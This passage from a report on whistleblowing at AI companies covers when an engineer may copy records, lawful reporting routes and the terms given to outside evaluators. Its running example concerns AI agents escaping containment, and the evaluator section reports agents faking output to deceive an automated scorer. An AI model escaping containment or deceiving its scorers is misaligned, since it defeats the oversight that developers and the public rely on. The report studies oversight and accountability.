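These wrongs are usually small, and a serious danger can outweigh them. Whether she was justified in making the copy depends on what she reasonably believed at the time, even if she never uses it. If managers correct the summary the following week, she no longer has a reason to keep the copy and should destroy it, unless she has a legal duty to preserve it.

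A company can ask an engineer not to repeat what she knows, but it can't reasonably expect her to forget it. If she writes notes from memory about what happened to her, they add little to what she already remembers. This reasoning doesn't apply to notes of technical details she would otherwise have forgotten.

### Copying "just in case"

Some engineers may want to build an archive before they know of any wrongdoing. They have a point, because an engineer who waits until her managers are hiding something may find that they have already cut off her access to the records.

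An engineer without a specific concern can't tell which files matter, so she will tend to copy too many. She also can't say what harm the copies would prevent or whether an authorised method would work just as well. Any of her colleagues could reason the same way. If a thousand employees each kept an archive, the company's secrets would be in a thousand homes, and almost none of the archives would ever serve a purpose.

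Copying company files "just in case" is therefore hard to justify. An engineer can much more easily defend keeping a private diary of dates, decisions and conversations that leaves out technical secrets, or keeping papers the company gave her to keep, such as her employment contract.

An engineer may have good reason to keep a record before she is sure that anyone has done wrong. If a manager tells her to leave a failed test out of a report, there could be an innocent explanation, but she now has a specific result to worry about. She could then be justified in keeping her own copy of that result if she has no better way to preserve it, but not in copying other files in the same folder.

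### Verdicts on the evaluator

In variant A, the evaluator writes private notes from memory. This is justified because notes without technical secrets do little harm and will help her give an accurate account later.

Variant B, in which she emails one incident report to herself, is the hardest case to judge. Her choice of document is easy to defend, but she has no clear reason to think the report will disappear. If she had learned that the company would delete it on Friday, and nobody else could preserve it by then, she would probably be justified in keeping a copy. On the facts so far, she should first look for an authorised way to preserve it. Sending it to a personal email account was a mistake in either case, because she could have chosen somewhere safer.

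She was wrong to take the whole folder in variant C. Copying only the logs might have been justified, but she had no reason to think she needed the rest. She can partly correct this by securely deleting what she doesn't need, though she should ask a lawyer first in case deletion destroys evidence.

Searching the executive's mailbox in variant D was also wrong, even if she copied nothing. The argument for unauthorised record-keeping applies to saving evidence she has already found, but here she was looking for more, although the logs were enough for a report. She also invaded the privacy of everyone who had written to that mailbox. Irish law might excuse the search if it turned up proof of a breach, but it would still have been wrong to look. Only a much graver emergency would justify the search, such as strong evidence that the mailbox held the only details of an imminent attack.

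### Conditions both sides could accept

Lawyers who usually oppose one another already agree on a good deal. Ellis, in *Taking Company Documents to Support Whistleblowing*, advises employers that copying may sometimes be permissible. Outten & Golden, a firm that writes for whistleblowers, warns them to take only what they reasonably need. Both are describing the law, but the moral arguments lead to similar conditions:

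- She has specific evidence of a serious danger, or of a false statement about one.
- She has good reason to think the record will disappear or become unavailable, and no authorised method would preserve it in time.
- She came across the record in her own work, without searching private files or using someone else's password.
- She takes only what she needs, and removes personal data and dangerous technical details wherever the evidence still makes sense without them.
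- She keeps the copy encrypted and away from personal email and shared devices.
- She takes it promptly to a lawyer or a public authority that can protect it and check it, and keeps it no longer than necessary.

An AI company could accept these conditions as a fair way to judge an employee afterwards without giving staff permission in advance. It could still discipline someone who took a whole folder or sent a log to a rival. An engineer would know roughly what she had to do to deserve leniency.

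They would still disagree about who decides whether the conditions hold. An engineer who doesn't trust her managers won't want them to judge whether she needed the copy, and managers won't want every employee to decide alone. A court could decide, but only after she had taken the risk. They might also disagree about how likely deletion must be to justify a copy. A one in ten chance of losing the only proof of a deadly danger seems enough, while the same chance of losing a record of a minor fault does not, and many cases fall between the two.

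People also disagree about whether an engineer who was right to copy a record should still accept punishment for it. Thezvi thinks people should break confidentiality only in extreme cases and then accept the consequences, though he would spare them lawsuits and blacklisting. Risking their jobs makes people think harder, and may prevent some of the mistakes that the unilateralist's curse predicts. But it most deters those who can least afford to lose their jobs, however strong their evidence is.

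## Lawful ways to preserve and report evidence

An engineer who can get a record preserved without copying it has no reason to risk her job by making a copy. A lawful alternative needs to preserve the evidence, get it to someone who can act on it, and protect the person who reports it, but most routes do only one or two of these.

| Route | Does it preserve the evidence? | Can the recipient act? | Does it protect the reporter? |
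|---|---|---|---|
| Internal channel | Only if the company keeps the record | Yes, managers can delay a release | The law covers many reports, but colleagues may guess who made them |
| Lawyer | A lawyer can demand that the company keep it | Not directly | Yes, lawyers must keep clients' confidences |
| State Attorney General | Yes, once officials demand it in time | Yes, if the company may have broken a law | Yes, if the report qualifies |
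| Member of Congress | Rarely, without a committee subpoena | Mostly by asking questions in public | It depends on the law she relies on |
| Information escrow | It keeps her account, not the company's log | Not until someone else reports the same thing | It hides her name but gives her few legal rights |
| External evaluator | Only what the company shares | Mostly by publishing, within agreed limits | Not clearly, in the United States |

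### Reporting inside the company

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. According to Greenberg Traurig, the company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must also share summaries of reports and responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report.

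A director who has received such a summary can't easily claim later that nobody mentioned the danger. But a company could release a model well before the next summary is due, and the process doesn't require anyone to keep the log the report describes.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sets out different processes for misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns", and the difference affects how evidence is gathered. If someone reports misconduct, an investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. A safety concern goes to the compliance team, which works with experts to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that it is a business decision the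 right people are already handling. Under the policy, this review is "not considered a formal investigation".

If the evaluator in the running example worked at OpenAI, she would therefore do better to report the misleading summary as possible misconduct, provided she had grounds, than to report only that the escape worried her. The policy's examples of misconduct include intentionally breaking the company's own rules on safe testing.

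AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) assesses how much OpenAI's new policy improves on its 2024 version. AIWI had compared the 2024 version with the EU directive and Transparency International's principles for whistleblowing systems, asked lawyers and academics to review its findings, and sent them to OpenAI. AIWI judged that the new policy at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when the findings arrived, so AIWI may not have caused the changes.

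AIWI also found that the policy doesn't provide for the monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, and that it has no appeal process or separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them down. AIWI assessed the policy's wording, not the experience of anyone who had used the channel, so an engineer can't use its score to predict how the company would treat her.

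Other companies have published less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (November 2025) compared eight developers and listed Anthropic as having no public whistleblowing policy. Anthropic published one soon afterwards, but it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing dangerous capabilities. AIWI interprets the whistleblowing policy as open to research partners and evaluation organisations as well as staff, which would let outside testers report internally too. AIWI also reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies as of January 2026.

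Reporting internally can be risky. AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most employees tell a manager first, so they would make up most of the cases even if internal reporting were no more dangerous than going outside. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board run the internal reporting channel independently of executives and company lawyers, since those lawyers have to protect the company's interests.

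An engineer can still help preserve evidence through an internal report. She can give the log's exact location and the date of the test, and ask the legal department for a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting particular records. OpenAI lists failure to keep records under a legal hold as misconduct. She could also include the file's hash, a short string computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file. An investigator could later use the hash to check that the company had produced the same file. The hash reveals almost nothing about the log's contents, and it can't be used to recover the file if someone deletes it.

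### Seeing a lawyer before copying anything

An engineer who is thinking of copying a record needs advice from her own lawyer first. Whether a particular copy is safe depends on her contract, where she works, what the record contains and what she plans to do with it, so she can't rely on general information. The company's lawyers can't advise her because they represent the company.

An engineer's lawyer can write to the company and demand that it preserve specified records. American companies have to keep relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, and the letter makes it hard for the company to claim later that it didn't expect one. In federal court, a judge can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime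 that carries up to 20 years in prison.

The letter has two weaknesses. It usually shows the company who is complaining, and it depends on a possible legal claim. Someone who has suffered no retaliation and has found no breach of law may have no claim, and then the company can probably keep deleting old logs as usual.

Engineers who can't easily afford a lawyer may still be able to get legal advice. METR notes that many whistleblower lawyers offer free consultations, and lists places to look for a lawyer, including AIWI's Contact Hub and a legal defence fund run by LASST, a non-profit concerned with safe science and technology. The fund also helps to pay legal expenses.

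### Regulators and Congress

When the company may have broken a law, reporting to a regulator comes closest to passing all three tests. An engineer can tell the California Attorney General which record to demand, without taking a copy, and the office can compel the company to hand it over. OpenAI refers its staff to the Attorney General's hotline, including for reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems. People outside California can similarly use the European AI Office's reporting tool, though they are not always protected from retaliation.

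Officials still have to understand what they receive. Ganz and Koch recommend that every agency receiving AI reports have its own technical experts or be able to consult outside ones. If an agency takes two months to work out why a log matters, the company may have deleted it by the time the agency asks for it.

Members of Congress have less power to obtain records, but an insider can help them ask better questions. In September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while". The senator asked OpenAI for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment, and asked whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood Research. The employee's remark contributed to a precise request without anyone publishing a log. However, California's whistleblower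 laws probably wouldn't protect an employee for making such a remark to a magazine.

Companies can decline to answer such letters. Koch et al. cite a complaint that OpenAI was "refusing to tell" members of Congress who had asked about other incidents. A committee can issue a subpoena, but one sympathetic member usually can't.

### Support organisations and information escrow

Several non-profits help engineers before they decide whether to report. The Signals Network offers whistleblowers legal, psychological and practical support. AIWI gives defence grants and runs Third Opinion, which Ganz and Koch describe as a way to question independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. The evaluator could use it to check whether she had misread the kind of behaviour she saw. She would find it hard to ask a question specific enough for an expert to answer but general enough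 to keep the company's secrets.

Psst.org, a non-profit for technology workers, offers an encrypted digital safe that can work as an information escrow. An escrow holds a person's account until someone else deposits a matching one:

1. The engineer writes down what she saw and deposits it, without sending it to a regulator or journalist.
2. The organisation compares it with other deposits about the same company or problem.
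3. If two accounts match, it contacts both people, who can decide whether to act together.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic described the general idea in 2012, and the non-profit Callisto has used it to connect survivors of sexual assault who name the same attacker. Nobody has to come forward first, and each person learns that others are worried too.

An escrow also reduces the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example of ten engineers who might each wrongly publish a log, the chance of a mistaken release falls from about 65 per cent to about 26 per cent if two of them must independently decide to release it.

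The same matching rule can also hold back a true warning. If the evaluator deposits her account, and each of the four colleagues who saw the same log independently has a 10 per cent chance of depositing one, the chance that she gets a match is about 34 per cent. Escrow therefore suits a practice that many people notice, such as managers repeatedly shortening safety tests, better than a single escape that five people know about. It is also a poor choice when the release is a week away.

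An engineer has little legal protection while her report is held in escrow. SB 53 doesn't list a non-profit escrow among its permitted recipients. If she deposits her account to get advice from the non-profit's lawyers, lawyer-client confidentiality may cover the account, but it won't shield a company document from the company or excuse how she obtained it. An account held until someone else comes forward may also fall outside the federal trade-secret immunity, because it isn't clear that she has deposited it to report or investigate anything yet. She would be safer depositing her own description, without files or technical secrets, and only after taking advice.

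### Evidence that companies must keep or report

Some legal duties preserve evidence even if no employee speaks up. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers a critical incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, instead of the usual 15 days.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further. According to METR's summary, signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep the documentation for at least five years. Officials can use the first report to decide what to ask for next, and any later change in the company's account will be in writing.

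From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to give their yearly auditors all the material reasonably necessary for the audit. Developers may insist that auditors read it on the premises and may restrict copying. Developers must keep the full audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, but this duty doesn't cover every log behind the auditor's conclusions.

None of these rules clearly requires a company to keep the raw log of every test. Most of the duties begin only once the company decides that an event qualifies as an incident. If managers classify an escape as a configuration fault, the log may be deleted on the same schedule as any other.

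### What METR and Redwood could see

External evaluators can examine records that no engineer could safely take home, but the investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that their findings depend heavily on the time and data they get. OpenAI at first planned to host METR and Redwood for two days, and they began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then invited them back twice and eventually gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. Because of the later visits, they substantially expanded and revised their report. The public would have received a much poorer account if the investigation had ended after two days.

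The investigators also tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. This is better than relying on the company's word, though the messages came from a copy that OpenAI supplied. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model involved.

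The investigation's seven agreed questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. An engineer with a log of a different escape would have had evidence relevant to a wider pattern, but it would have been outside the investigation's scope.

Even a complete set of logs can be misleading. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained output that agents had faked while testing ways to deceive an automated scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. A copied log might also contain faked output, and an engineer working alone would be less likely to notice it.

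### What companies have promised since

Before the attack, METR (2026) had evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve METR's published post. After the attack, Anthropic and then Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI also signed the White House accord, but President Trump called the accord's commitments only "morally binding", as Koch et al. report.

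OpenAI also published principles for outside assessors that month. They include time to fix problems before findings are published, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Allowing that time is sensible for a security hole, but a long delay could keep a finding from the public until after a release.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms are in some ways better than those of a short visit. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

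Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out narrower terms for a six-week project and says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because many of the worst known incidents happened during testing or internal use. But Transluce's full findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

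These assessors are still poorly suited to receiving confidential warnings. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A researcher told NPR that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that assessors may ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

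Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and concludes that the programme is welcome but falls short of Altman's promise. The confirmation rule guards against publishing one person's mistake, and Apollo may reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something. An approved employee could therefore help by telling an assessor, as part of her job, which log to request. An employee who did the same without approval could lose the company's trust, as Balesni says he did for speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

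### Where every lawful route fails

Suppose the company will delete the log of the model's escape on Friday, and the evaluator cannot show that a law was broken or that the danger is large enough to fall under SB 53. She asks for a legal hold, and her manager refuses. A lawyer can write to the company but has no obvious legal claim to cite. The Attorney General has no clear authority to intervene when a danger is lawful, and is unlikely to act within days. The embedded assessors would have to involve the company before talking to her, and an escrow would preserve only her own description.

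In that situation she has no dependable lawful way to save the log. She can keep notes that leave out technical secrets, and she can repeat her warning to the board. But if the company later denies the escape, she will have only her own account to counter the summary, in which it was described as a configuration fault.

She would have more options if the company had broken the law. METR points out that an Illinois provision taking effect in January 2027 will protect good-faith disclosure of any violation of the state's new AI safety law and does not specify who may receive the disclosure, so it may cover disclosures to the press. The provision would not help with a danger that involves no violation, and it doesn't require the company to keep the evidence.
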